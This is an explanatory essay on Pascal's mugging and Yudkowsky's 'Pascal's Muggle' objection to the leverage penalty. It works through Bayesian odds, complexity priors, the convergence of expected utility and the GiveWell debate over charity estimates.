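# Pascal's Muggle: when a prior against vast influence resists overwhelming evidence

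## Pascal's mugging and how belief responds to evidence

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger asks for a small sum, usually five dollars, and claims that handing it over will save an astronomical number of lives. The claim is almost certainly false, but the stakes are so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, they are worth far more than five dollars. Under the usual theory of rational choice, paying therefore seems rational. Hardly anyone thinks it wise to pay, and people who have studied the case disagree about which part of the theory is wrong.

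One reply to Pascal's mugging is that a claim to decide the fate of N people should start with a probability of only about 1/N (the "leverage penalty"), so that its probability falls as fast as the stakes rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, objected in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that anyone who reasons this way could never come to believe a true claim with very large stakes, whatever they saw. He called such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter novels. The objection depends on how far evidence can raise the probability of a claim that starts out extremely improbable.

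### The mugging of 2007

Yudkowsky (2007) named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far too large to write out, whose notation is discussed below. The story assumes that our world is a computer simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, and that the stranger can contact whoever runs it. Yudkowsky's 2013 retelling replaces the threat with an offer to save lives, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

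That arithmetic is expected value. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each available action, and takes the action with the largest sum. Let N be the number of lives at stake, let p be the amount by which paying raises the probability that those people live, and let c be the worth of five dollars, measured in lives. Then paying comes out ahead whenever

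p × N > c.

Yudkowsky granted that the probability p is tiny. But even if p were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

Several readers objected in the comments that the stranger might just as well kill everyone because he got the money, so the two possibilities cancel and p is zero. That works only if they cancel exactly. Another commenter answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and if that tips the balance towards paying by even one part in some ordinary large number, N outweighs everything else in the calculation. Pascal's original wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God because heaven is infinitely good, is easier to escape. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and it is easy to argue that two infinite stakes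 offset each other, whereas finite stakes leave a remainder if the probabilities differ even slightly.

Yudkowsky had no solution. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would have no such instinct. He considered penalising any hypothesis that takes a great deal of computing time or memory to simulate. This would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes far less computation to simulate. He called the idea a hack. The leverage penalty later ran into a similar difficulty, with unwanted consequences for physics.

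### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

How low should p be, and how should it change if the stranger produces some evidence? On the Bayesian account an agent begins with a prior, the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question, and moves to a posterior by Bayes' theorem alone. (Philosophers call this conditionalization; "standard updating" will do here.) The theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with a 7/12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. In this form, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the rule is a single multiplication:

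posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

A prior of one in a million is not a serious obstacle to belief, as Yudkowsky shows in *Pascal's Muggle* with a coin. If you flip it twenty times, any particular sequence of results has a prior probability of 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, yet after watching the flips you rightly believe that the sequence you saw occurred.

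To apply the theorem, suppose that you write down a wrong sequence one time in a hundred, and that all the possible wrong sequences are equally likely. If the sequence on your paper is the true one, the chance of your writing it was 0.99. If the coin produced some other sequence, the chance of your writing this one was 0.01 divided by 1,048,575, the number of possible wrong sequences. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 104 million. The prior odds were 1 to 1,048,575, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1, which means the probability that the sequence is the true one has risen from about one in a million to 99%.

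Taking the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio expresses the evidence in bits, which can be added instead of multiplied. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024. In the coin example, you start at about −20 bits, receive a little under 27, and finish between 6 and 7 bits in favour. In an example from *Bayes' rule*, on the explanatory site Arbital, a hypothesis that starts at −30 bits and gains 5 bits of support is still very unlikely, at −25.

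People often receive large quantities of evidence. Mark Xu pointed out in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the odds of a stranger being named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. After he introduces himself, the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that this is his name. Two spoken words therefore provide a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or roughly 24 bits of evidence. Some readers felt there was a trick in this argument, and I think one of them, Marcello Herreshoff, found it.

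Suppose that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driver's licence. Then no amount of checking licences can make you more than 99.9% sure of someone's identity, because the thief's licence looks the same as a real one. The last few bits of evidence may be impossible to get, even though the first twenty are easy.

An improbable observation ought to arouse suspicion when a reasonable alternative would explain it. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, imagined a scientist who expects random zeros and ones and finds them alternating perfectly. A fair coin is as likely to produce that pattern as any other of the same length, but the scientist can think of a reasonable alternative that would produce it, and so has grounds to doubt the coin. The mugger's speech is suspicious for the same reason. A liar after five dollars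 would say exactly the same thing, and liars are common, so the mugger's word alone provides very few bits of evidence.

### Why complexity does not keep up

The theorem doesn't specify the prior. A popular proposal, which Ray Solomonoff made precise in 1964, is to favour simple hypotheses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K of a hypothesis as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer produce it. The hypothesis's prior is 2^−K, so each extra bit halves it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million, like the coin sequence, and needs about 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds.

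This complexity penalty has two known defects. First, the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of computer, and for any string one can design a contrived machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance, though they concede that no rigorous definition of a "natural" machine exists. Second, no one can compute the prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses both problems. The mugging still works despite them, because it depends only on the rough idea that improbability grows with the length of the description.

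By that measure, the stranger's story is more complex than its few English words suggest. Yudkowsky remarked that Thor is a worse explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, because a program that simulates a whole mind is much longer than one that simulates electromagnetism. A full account of the mugger would have to include the physics of the outer universe and the state of mind behind the offer. The resulting complexity penalty is an adequate defence against a promise to save a googol (10^100) lives. A penalty of 332 bits multiplies the prior probability by about 10^−100. If the story takes 400 bits, the expected number of lives saved is around 10^−20, which is too small to justify paying.

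Now let the stranger promise a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset that number the story would need a complexity of roughly 3.3 × 10^100 bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Yet the program that computes a googolplex is barely longer than the one that computes a googol; it has one more exponentiation in it. Write k for the bits that the rest of the story takes and K(N) for the bits that specify the number. Then

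expected lives saved ≈ N × 2^−(k + K(N)).

Even if k and K(N) together take a million bits, which makes the prior about 10^−301,030, the expected number of lives is still 10^(10^100 − 301,030). The penalty subtracts only a six-digit number from a 101-digit exponent.

A googolplex is small compared with the number in the original mugging. Yudkowsky wrote that number in up-arrow notation, Donald Knuth's shorthand for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. The mugger's number has a fourth arrow, which repeats the three-arrow operation. Each arrow adds only one character to the description, and the complexity penalty depends on the length of a program, not on how long it runs or how much memory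 it uses.

An agent with this prior still has the problem if it walks away from strangers, because it also gives some weight to hypotheses on which its slightest movement affects 3↑↑4 people, and a little less weight to others on which it affects 3↑↑5. The terms in its expected utility sum keep growing, so the sum does not converge. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a result of this kind. His agent gives every computable environment that fits its observations a positive probability, and those probabilities stay above some positive computable function. Its utilities grow at least as fast as some unbounded computable function. For such an agent, the expected utility of any action it has not yet tried is undefined. The proof constructs a series of environments whose payoffs overtake every computable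 function infinitely often. The probabilities cannot shrink that fast, so infinitely many terms of the sum have a size of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that choose between whole policies, and suggested that a cap on utility might be the simplest solution.

### Bostrom's smaller offer

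Many philosophers know the mugging from a different version, Nick Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet. At first Pascal resists, assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance that the man will come back with ten times the money at perhaps one in a thousand, and when the mugger raises the promise to two thousand times, Pascal replies that this is much less likely.

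Then the mugger claims magical powers, and Pascal makes what may be a mistake: he agrees to a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that the man both has the powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, which at those odds is worth 100 days in expectation, a net gain of 99. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

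Yudkowsky complained that this number is too small to show the problem. He was willing to give a random person less than one chance in 10^18 of being what he called a Matrix Lord. At one chance in 10^20, Bostrom's offer is worth a hundredth of a day, so Pascal should refuse it even without a special principle about large promises. An exponential penalty can be outweighed only by a payoff built with at least two exponentiations, such as a googolplex. Yudkowsky also held that stakes on the scale of the visible universe, with its 10^80 atoms, should not cause this problem, and he regretted that people had begun to call any high-stakes charitable appeal a "Pascal's mugging".

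The complaint is a fair criticism of Bostrom's figures, but less so of his dialogue. Pascal fixes his probability for promises of any size before he hears the offer, so the mugger could just as easily have promised a googolplex of days. The mugger wins because Pascal stops lowering his probability as the promise grows. Under the leverage penalty, he would keep lowering it without limit.

### A prior of zero

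If we give the stranger's story a probability of exactly 0, the expected value of paying him is zero whatever he promises, but no evidence can ever reverse the decision. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that prior odds of 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0 to 1. Measured in bits, the hypothesis's log odds are minus infinity.

Lindley thought this unreasonably rigid and proposed that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, an agent should give none of them a probability of zero. He named this rule after Oliver Cromwell, who had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley made an exception for logic and calculation, since a proof can settle the millionth digit of π.

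His illustration is a scientist who is certain that a series of zeros and ones comes from a process with even chances. After seeing a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still puts the chance that the next digit is a one at a half. This doesn't violate the laws of probability. The scientist gave every other kind of process a prior of zero, so the hundred zeros can't make any of them more probable.

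The complexity penalty respects Cromwell's rule, because 2^−K is never zero for a hypothesis of finite length. A prior of one in a googolplex technically does too, since enough evidence could raise it to even odds. But that would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky argued that for any human observer such odds work "pretty much the same way" as a probability of zero.

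## The leverage penalty before 2013

The leverage penalty grew out of a two-sentence comment that the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow blogger at Overcoming Bias, left under *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. Other readers had wanted to give a low prior to any state of the world in which a great many people come to harm, such as a universe with 3↑↑↑↑3 people in danger. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such states have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". On his view such a universe may well exist, but one ordinary person is unlikely to control what happens in it.

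Yudkowsky at first mistook Hanson's proposal for an arbitrary penalty on large numbers of victims. He changed his mind only when another commenter, Michael Vassar, called Hanson's point "fairly trivially provable", which prompted him to look for the proof. He then wrote that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence. The probability that any one person's yes-or-no decision controls the existence of all of them must therefore fall in proportion to their number.

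Yudkowsky had spent much of the thread rejecting penalties that lacked a reason of this kind. One reader argued that anyone who can talk about 3↑↑↑↑3 people can just as well talk about a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that a probability has to come out of some calculation, and that people can't just choose a convenient one. He pointed out to another reader that the first nuclear physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that anything so deadly must have a low prior, because an outcome isn't less probable just because it is worse.

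Wanting to keep five dollars is no better a reason. Hanson's reason doesn't depend on the money, and it applies equally to a stranger who asks for nothing or brings good news. But the complaint about the physicists still partly applies to it. Anyone able to burn the atmosphere in the 1940s could have killed more than two billion people, so the penalty would have lowered the prior for that danger too, by up to 31 bits. A calculation in well-tested physics can supply that much evidence, so the physicists would still have had good reason to do one.

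### Counting the people in control

Yudkowsky set out the proof in *Pascal's Muggle*, starting with two limits. First, at most ten people can be "solely responsible" for the same event, if the phrase covers any chain of causes that runs through at most ten people's decisions. Second, each person's "fate" can be at stake at most ten times, if the word means something so final that at most ten decisions of similar weight settle how well a person's life goes.

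Now let reality contain M agents. Between them they have at most 10M occasions on which someone settles a fate, and each occasion has at most ten people responsible for it. That leaves room for at most 100M pairings of a responsible person with an affected one. An agent who is solely responsible for N people uses up N of those pairings, so there can be at most 100M/N such agents. The chance that an agent drawn at random from all M is one of them is therefore at most

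(100M/N) ÷ M = 100/N.

In a world of a million agents, for example, at most a thousand could each be responsible for 100,000 people, which is one agent in a thousand. If only one decision determines each person's fate, the limit drops to 10/N. The tens are loose guesses, but doubling one of them changes the result by only one bit. A factor of 100 is also negligible next to a googolplex, so the limit is usually shortened to 1/N.

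The total M cancels, so you don't need to know how many agents exist. The count gives the share of agents who hold vast influence. To use that share as your own prior, you also have to assume that, before you look at any evidence, you are a random draw from all agents. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning anthropic because it starts from the question of which observer you are likely to be.

A commenter in 2007 saw that this step conflicts with the complexity penalty. Suppose the mugger adds that the people he will simulate all know they are powerless. You have no such knowledge, so if his story is true, you must be the one in control. A complexity prior penalizes that story only for the length of its description, which is far less than 10^50 bits, and not for your unusual position in it. Getting Hanson's result therefore requires changing the prior. Yudkowsky thought the mugger's addition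 makes no difference, because in any world where people hold such power, nearly all the minds are still subject to it.

Someone then remarked that anyone who adopted the changed prior would also have to accept the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. The argument treats you as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If their number is vast, you would be unlikely to be among the first hundred billion, so you should expect a smaller total. The leverage penalty has a similar consequence, because it makes it improbable that you are an early human whose conduct decides whether a vast future happens.

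Yudkowsky also gave a version of the argument without people. A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for an event and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. If at most 100 nodes can occupy a special controlling position with respect to 3↑↑↑3 others, then a node picked at random from a finite graph has at most a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of being one of them. This version avoids the question of who counts as an agent, which matters because commenters in 2007 had already tried to get around Hanson's point by replacing the people with pigs or with one gigantic mind. The argument covers only finite graphs, and Yudkowsky responded that if problems arise only when infinity is involved, infinity itself may be at fault.

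### Why a larger promise stops helping

Let q be the probability that the rest of the mugger's story is true, given that you are in the position he describes: he has the powers, and he will use them if you pay. (A complexity penalty can still make q small.) Taking the prior at its upper limit,

expected lives saved = N × (100/N) × q = 100q.

N has cancelled out, so the offer is worth the same whether the stranger promises to save a million people or a googolplex. If q is one in ten billion, the offer is worth a hundred-millionth of a life. Paying would make sense only if the cheapest other way to save a life cost more than 500 million dollars.

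One reader explained in the 2007 thread that your own position is improbable, as well as the mugger's. We can easily imagine a world in which everybody meets the same absurdly powerful being, but they couldn't all control the fate of everybody else, because too many people would then have sole control over the same thing. If the being's choice doesn't depend on yours, you have no reason to pay him.

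In the essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern compares different rates at which the probability could fall as the promised payoff N grows. If it falls more slowly than N grows, say as 1/√N, the expected value still rises with N, and the mugger only has to name a larger number. If it falls in proportion, as 1/N, the expected value stays constant. If it falls faster, say as 1/N², larger promises are worth less than smaller ones.

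The second and third rates both stop the mugging, but Gwern prefers the proportional one because an agent whose probabilities fall faster can be led into inconsistency. Instead of asking for 20 dollars at once, the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times, with a correspondingly smaller promise each time. Each small promise is more credible for its size than the large one, so the agent may accept all 2,000 deals after refusing a single deal with the same total. This argument adds to Hanson's, which shows only that the chance is at most about 100/N and so doesn't rule out a faster decline.

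Gwern also doubts the proportional rate. It seems odd to him to expect the same return from every offer, whatever its size. He also objects that action on global warming would affect everyone over the coming centuries, perhaps trillions of people, so on this view we should start by giving humanity about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to do anything about it. He finds that unduly pessimistic. It would be as a final opinion, but as a prior it is a deficit of about 40 bits, which is less evidence than you get when two strangers tell you their names.

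### The dispute over charity estimates

Donors also have to decide how sceptical to be of large claims. Holden Karnofsky addressed this question in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He argued against donors who roughly estimate how much good a dollar does and then act on that estimate without adjusting it. Some of these donors favoured charities that try to prevent human extinction, reasoning that the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success was enough to justify giving.

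Karnofsky's example is a choice between two restaurants, a new one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. Three reviews can easily be a fluke, so a sensible diner adjusts the new restaurant's score towards that of an ordinary restaurant. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value the same way.

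He then applied the idea to Pascal's mugging. Suppose that experience has given you a prior for the value of your actions in the form of a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone estimates that a certain action is worth X, but so roughly that the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of X too. The rule for combining two bell curves is to average their means, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², so

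adjusted value = (X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. This adjustment is harsher than the leverage penalty, under which all large promises have the same expected value. The two also differ in basis, because Karnofsky's prior summarises what a person's actions have been worth in the past and doesn't count agents.

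Steven Kaas replied at length in early 2013 in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. He granted the basic point and illustrated it with an imaginary charity for inventing "metawidgets". Before any research, the charity has a 50% chance of a return of 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a return of 100, and otherwise returns nothing. The return of 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value, and the return of 100 contributes only 0.01. Suppose an analysis then reports that the return is 100. The analysis is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three returns at random, so it is four times as likely to report 100 if the return really is 100 than if it isn't. This raises the larger return's contribution from 1/50 of the smaller one's to 4/50, so the smaller return still contributes more.

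Kaas objected to Karnofsky's use of a bell curve as the prior. Under that prior, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10^22 times less probable than the mean, a difference of 72 bits. Because the estimate's error grows with the claimed value, the estimate raises the odds of that value over zero by a factor of only 1.65, or less than one bit, however large the claim is. Extreme returns therefore remain improbable in Karnofsky's model mainly because the prior nearly rules them out. Kaas argued that nobody has grounds for such certainty, and that people who had held priors like this in the past would have made false predictions.

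He backed this up with a case that has enormous stakes but ordinary evidence. Asteroids as large as the one involved in the dinosaurs' extinction strike about once every hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. Astronomers had ruled out an imminent impact on that scale for roughly 100 million dollars. By Kaas's rough arithmetic, every 10,000 dollars had saved one existing life in expectation, plus a ten-billionth of humanity's future. If international aid saves a life for 1,000 dollars, the asteroid search matches it as long as the whole future is worth at least ten times as much as everyone now alive. The frequency of impacts comes from geology and astronomy, so a donor who accepts this estimate isn't relying on anything like a mugger's word.

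Kaas also answered a second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, in which Karnofsky argued that several independent lines of inquiry can support a very high estimate. Kaas agreed that they help, but only because together they provide stronger evidence. Two independent observations with likelihood ratios of 2 provide exactly as much evidence as one with a ratio of 4.

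Karnofsky's reply reduced the disagreement. He said his prior concerned how much better one action is than the alternatives, and didn't imply that any particular event was nearly impossible. He accepted that a charity working against extinction could be a good choice if it made a strong case for its effectiveness, and objected only to the argument that a tiny chance is enough. He also didn't think that a tiny prior prevents anyone from changing their mind. His example, much like the coin flips, was hearing which whole number someone has drawn at random between 1 and 10^100.

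### 166 bits

Yudkowsky joined this exchange with a quickly written comment about what Hanson's penalty would imply for such charities. If preventing extinction would affect 10^50 future lives, the penalty sets the prior at about 10^−50. Since 10^50 is roughly 2^166, the claim needs "just" 166 bits of evidence to reach even odds. A written record of 166 coin flips would overcome a prior that low.

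One reader objected to the word "just", because 166 independent bits is a lot to ask of a novel argument. Yudkowsky conceded that the word was strange and said he had meant only that the evidence is attainable in principle, since a person's senses take in a few million bits per second. That comparison is too generous, because most of what the senses take in has no bearing on the hypothesis. The reader had a point, because although a written record of 166 coin flips would supply about that much evidence, an argument about the distant future may have no comparable source.

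Yudkowsky's better defence was that anyone who takes a prior of 10^−50 at face value should also take the strength of the evidence at face value. Someone who says that no evidence could ever amount to 166 bits, because people have hallucinated stranger things, should be just as wary of extreme priors, since the penalty may not apply or someone may have miscalculated the 10^−50.

Yudkowsky thought the penalty also implied that, after moderate evidence for a charity of this kind, the most probable explanation would be that you are living in a simulation of the past. The simulation would account for everything you see without putting you in an improbably influential position. The penalty therefore gives no reason to doubt that the charity's methods would work in an unsimulated world. Yudkowsky suspected that Karnofsky would reject this conclusion, and said that if so, Karnofsky should reject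 the penalty too.

For stakes of this size, the penalty looked harmless because the evidence it requires grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 10^50 lives to 10^80 multiplies the stakes by 10^30 but adds only about 100 bits to the evidence required. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calculated the penalty for humanity as a whole, assuming that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and that the hundred billion people born so far share responsibility for it. With ten occasions for each fate, the prior is 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^−68, which requires about 226 bits of evidence to overcome.

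Up-arrow numbers are different because taking the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 removes only one level from its tower of threes. The evidence required is still far more than anyone could obtain. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his reply to the reader who had boggled, saying the penalty makes influence over 3↑↑↑3 future lives "absolutely implausible", whatever information a person could gather.

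## The Muggle objection of May 2013

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky treated this implausibility as a possible reason to reject the leverage penalty. He illustrated the problem with two scenes, one about magic and one about physics. Both involve a googolplex people, a number far smaller than 3↑↑↑3 but large enough to cause the problem.

### The portal

A shabby stranger offers to help a googolplex people if you give him five dollars. You refuse because you think the probability that you can affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies twinkling inside them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a keyboard. People in a nearby street start screaming, so they evidently see it too. The stranger explains that philosophers in his world disagree about how to sum expected utilities, and that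 he wants to show a video of this encounter at a conference.

When you still refuse, the stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to let you play with the program that runs the universes in question. You reply that neither would help. Watching a hundred coin flips can overcome a prior of one in 10^30, but overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex requires on the order of a googol bits. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and faked the evidence.

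You concede that the stranger is a Matrix Lord, but you can't believe that he will save a googolplex people if you pay him. He points to a green button that would save them and asks why you can't believe it. When you give the same answer, he vanishes in a puff of purple mist, and the screams outside continue.

The concession matters because the portal is much better evidence of the stranger's powers than of the number he mentioned. A Matrix Lord who intends to save nobody could open the same portal. That hypothesis gives you no great influence, so the leverage penalty barely lowers its probability, and most of the probability shifts to it after the portal appears.

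### The equations

A few days later, you are at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings you a theory of dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Her equations are very simple and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. You study them and tell her they are far too improbable to believe. If they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and, by your rough calculation, create about a googolplex people. Those people would never exist if we destroyed ourselves first, so people alive today could affect a googolplex others. The prior probability of having that much influence is about one in a googolplex.

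The colleague is harder to dismiss than the mugger because she isn't asking for money and has no reason to lie. A complexity penalty alone would favour her theory, because its equations are short.

Sharing the responsibility doesn't help much either. If the hundred billion or so people born so far all share it, the prior rises by a factor of 10^11, which reduces the evidence needed by about 37 bits out of more than a googol.

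One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* objected that nobody evaluates physical theories this way. The reader argued that by the physicist's logic, we should doubt Archimedes's law of buoyancy, which affected billions of people by leading to ocean travel and naval warfare, and nuclear fission, which could still prevent countless future lives. The reader thought we should also doubt relativity, because it stops future generations from reaching distant stars.

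Someone answered that relativity is credible under the penalty, because a speed limit reduces our influence. As for Archimedes, a factor of 10^10, or about 33 bits, is insignificant next to the evidence of seeing something float in a bathtub. The penalty therefore barely affects existing physics and causes trouble only for theories with enormous implications. The reader's main complaint, that physicists should judge a theory by its fit with the data, doesn't really conflict with Yudkowsky's purpose, since the scene works only if the physicist's refusal seems absurd.

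### The argument in steps

Both scenes rest on the same argument:

1. Before any evidence, the probability that you decide the fate of N people is about 1/N.
2. Under standard updating, you reach even odds only if the likelihood ratio of your evidence is about N.
3. Whatever you experience, there is some chance ε that you would have the same experience although the claim is false. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/ε.
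4. For any human being, ε is far larger than one in a googolplex.
5. So no experience can convince you that you decide the fate of a googolplex people, even if you do.

The second step is Bayes' theorem. The third follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio, whose numerator is a probability and so can't be more than 1. Together with the first step they give a limit on what you can come to believe:

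posterior odds ≤ 1/(N × ε).

The conclusion counts against the leverage penalty only if you think a sensible person could discover that they had such influence. Yudkowsky expected the scenes to persuade people that this is possible. Anyone who agrees has to give up the prior, the claim about ε, or standard updating. Someone who wants to keep all three can still argue that the Muggle's behaviour is less foolish than his beliefs, an option Yudkowsky also explored.

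### How much evidence fits in a lifetime

For a googolplex people, you would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky compared such requirements with a deliberately generous estimate of the evidence a person could ever receive. He assumed that the senses supply a million bits a second for a century and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. That gave a largest possible likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), "at the absurdly most".

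His assumptions actually lead to a smaller number. A century is about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the senses deliver about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. If each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing by mistake, it can favour the claim by a factor of at most 10^12. When the errors are independent these factors multiply, which gives

(10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(3.8 × 10^16).

The difference doesn't affect the argument, because even Yudkowsky's larger figure is far too small to overcome the prior. Multiplying a prior of 1/10^(10^100) by 10^(10^26) only lowers the exponent from 10^100 to 10^100 − 10^26, a number whose first 74 digits are all nines. Reaching even odds would take 10^74 lifetimes of flawless evidence.

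### The chance of a false appearance

This ceiling is far too high because it treats each sensory bit as independent evidence. A million billion independent errors would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce a convincing portal, but a single hallucination, drug, dream or sufficiently elaborate trick could produce the whole scene, including the screams from the street. As with the forged driver's licence, looking again doesn't help if the same fault affects both observations.

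The limit that matters in practice is therefore 1/ε. Yudkowsky suggested that on an ordinary morning you would give less than one chance in a billion to seeing the sky split open that day. If we take 10^−9 as the value of ε, the portal multiplies the odds by at most a billion. Ignoring any complexity penalty and taking the leverage penalty as exactly 1/N, the results are:

| Lives promised | Odds before the portal | Odds after the portal |
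|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 to 10^6 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10^9 | 1 to 10^9 | 1 to 1 |
| 10^12 | 1 to 10^12 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 10^80 | 1 to 10^80 | 1 to 10^71 |
| A googolplex | 1 to 10^(10^100) | 1 to 10^(10^100 − 9) |

The Muggle problem therefore arises at numbers far smaller than a googolplex. A trillion lives is only a little over a hundred times the world's present population, yet even after seeing the portal, you would give the offer only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine.

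Further checks can reduce ε only so far. Photographing the portal, questioning the crowd and waiting for reports from observatories on other continents would make a local trick less likely. But you might be hallucinating the photographs and the reports, and no check rules out a genuine Matrix Lord who is lying about the number. If you think there is one chance in 10^20 of meeting a powerful liar who would put on the whole display, ε can't fall below about 10^−20, however many planets he moves. The odds that an offer of 10^30 lives is genuine then stay at 1 to 10^10 or worse.

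### Why Earth is different

According to the table, you can't believe a stranger who offers 10^80 lives, even after seeing the portal. Yet Yudkowsky thought you could be confident that the people of early Earth, including you, decide the fate of about 10^80 centuries of life. He calculated a prior of 10^−68 for this, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome, and a portal with an ε of 10^−9 supplies only 30.

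The rest comes from ordinary experience. If the universe is as it appears, only about 10^11 of those 10^80 centuries belong to people in biological bodies on Earth, and nearly all the others lie in the distant future. When you look around your room, you see what an inhabitant of Earth would expect to see and hardly anybody else would. As long as no more than about 10^11 of the other centuries contain the same experience, the likelihood ratio is at least 10^69, which is enough.

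The two cases require different kinds of error. An ordinary person on Earth could hallucinate a portal after taking the wrong drug and still be right about being on Earth. An inhabitant of some future galaxy who wrongly believed they lived on early Earth would need an entire false life, with consistent memories and surroundings. So ε can be one in a billion for the portal and, if Yudkowsky is right, less than one in 10^69 for the room.

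Yudkowsky extended the argument to individuals. Suppose that only 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that prevents human extinction. Being one of them is 10^7 times less probable than being one of the 10^11 people on Earth, which adds only about 23 bits of improbability to the 226 bits for being on Earth at all. A donor can easily get 23 bits of evidence, because few people hallucinate visiting such a project's donation page and clicking the button. Yudkowsky therefore thought that anyone who rejects the donor's influence as too special should also doubt that they live on Earth.

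The weak point is the phrase "at face value". Future civilisations might run ancestor simulations, detailed recreations of the past with conscious people in them. If they devoted more than one part in 10^69 of all future life to recreating lives like ours, the simulated people would outnumber the real ones, and you could no longer tell which you are by looking around the room. Nobody knows whether future civilisations will exceed that tiny share.

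Yudkowsky considered a case with 10^20 simulated versions of your experience for every real one. This would reduce your probable influence by the same factor, from 10^80 to a still vast 10^60. He also held that at stakes of this size you can accept the penalty without believing in the simulations, a softer position than in his earlier comment about charities. The 226 bits are therefore available if such simulations are rare enough, but the penalty doesn't determine whether they are.

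If a googolplex people exist, this uncertainty stops mattering. If one in a billion of them hallucinates a portal and an offer at some point, there are 10^(10^100 − 9) false portals. By Hanson's count, at most about a hundred people can be in the position the stranger describes. Even if hallucinations were a trillion times rarer, the comparison would not noticeably change.

Yudkowsky expected that even Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form with false memories when particles come together by chance, would outnumber those with genuine influence over 3↑↑↑3 people. He concluded that you must either believe that your experiences are as rare as your supposed influence or stop taking the situation at face value.

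A defender of the penalty can use the same count to argue that the Muggle is right. Almost everyone who seems to have influence over a googolplex people is mistaken, so a rule of never believing it gives the correct answer in all but a hundred or so cases. I find this convincing as a defence of the belief, but much less reassuring about the hundred or so people who do have that influence, because each of them fails to save a googolplex lives by refusing to pay.

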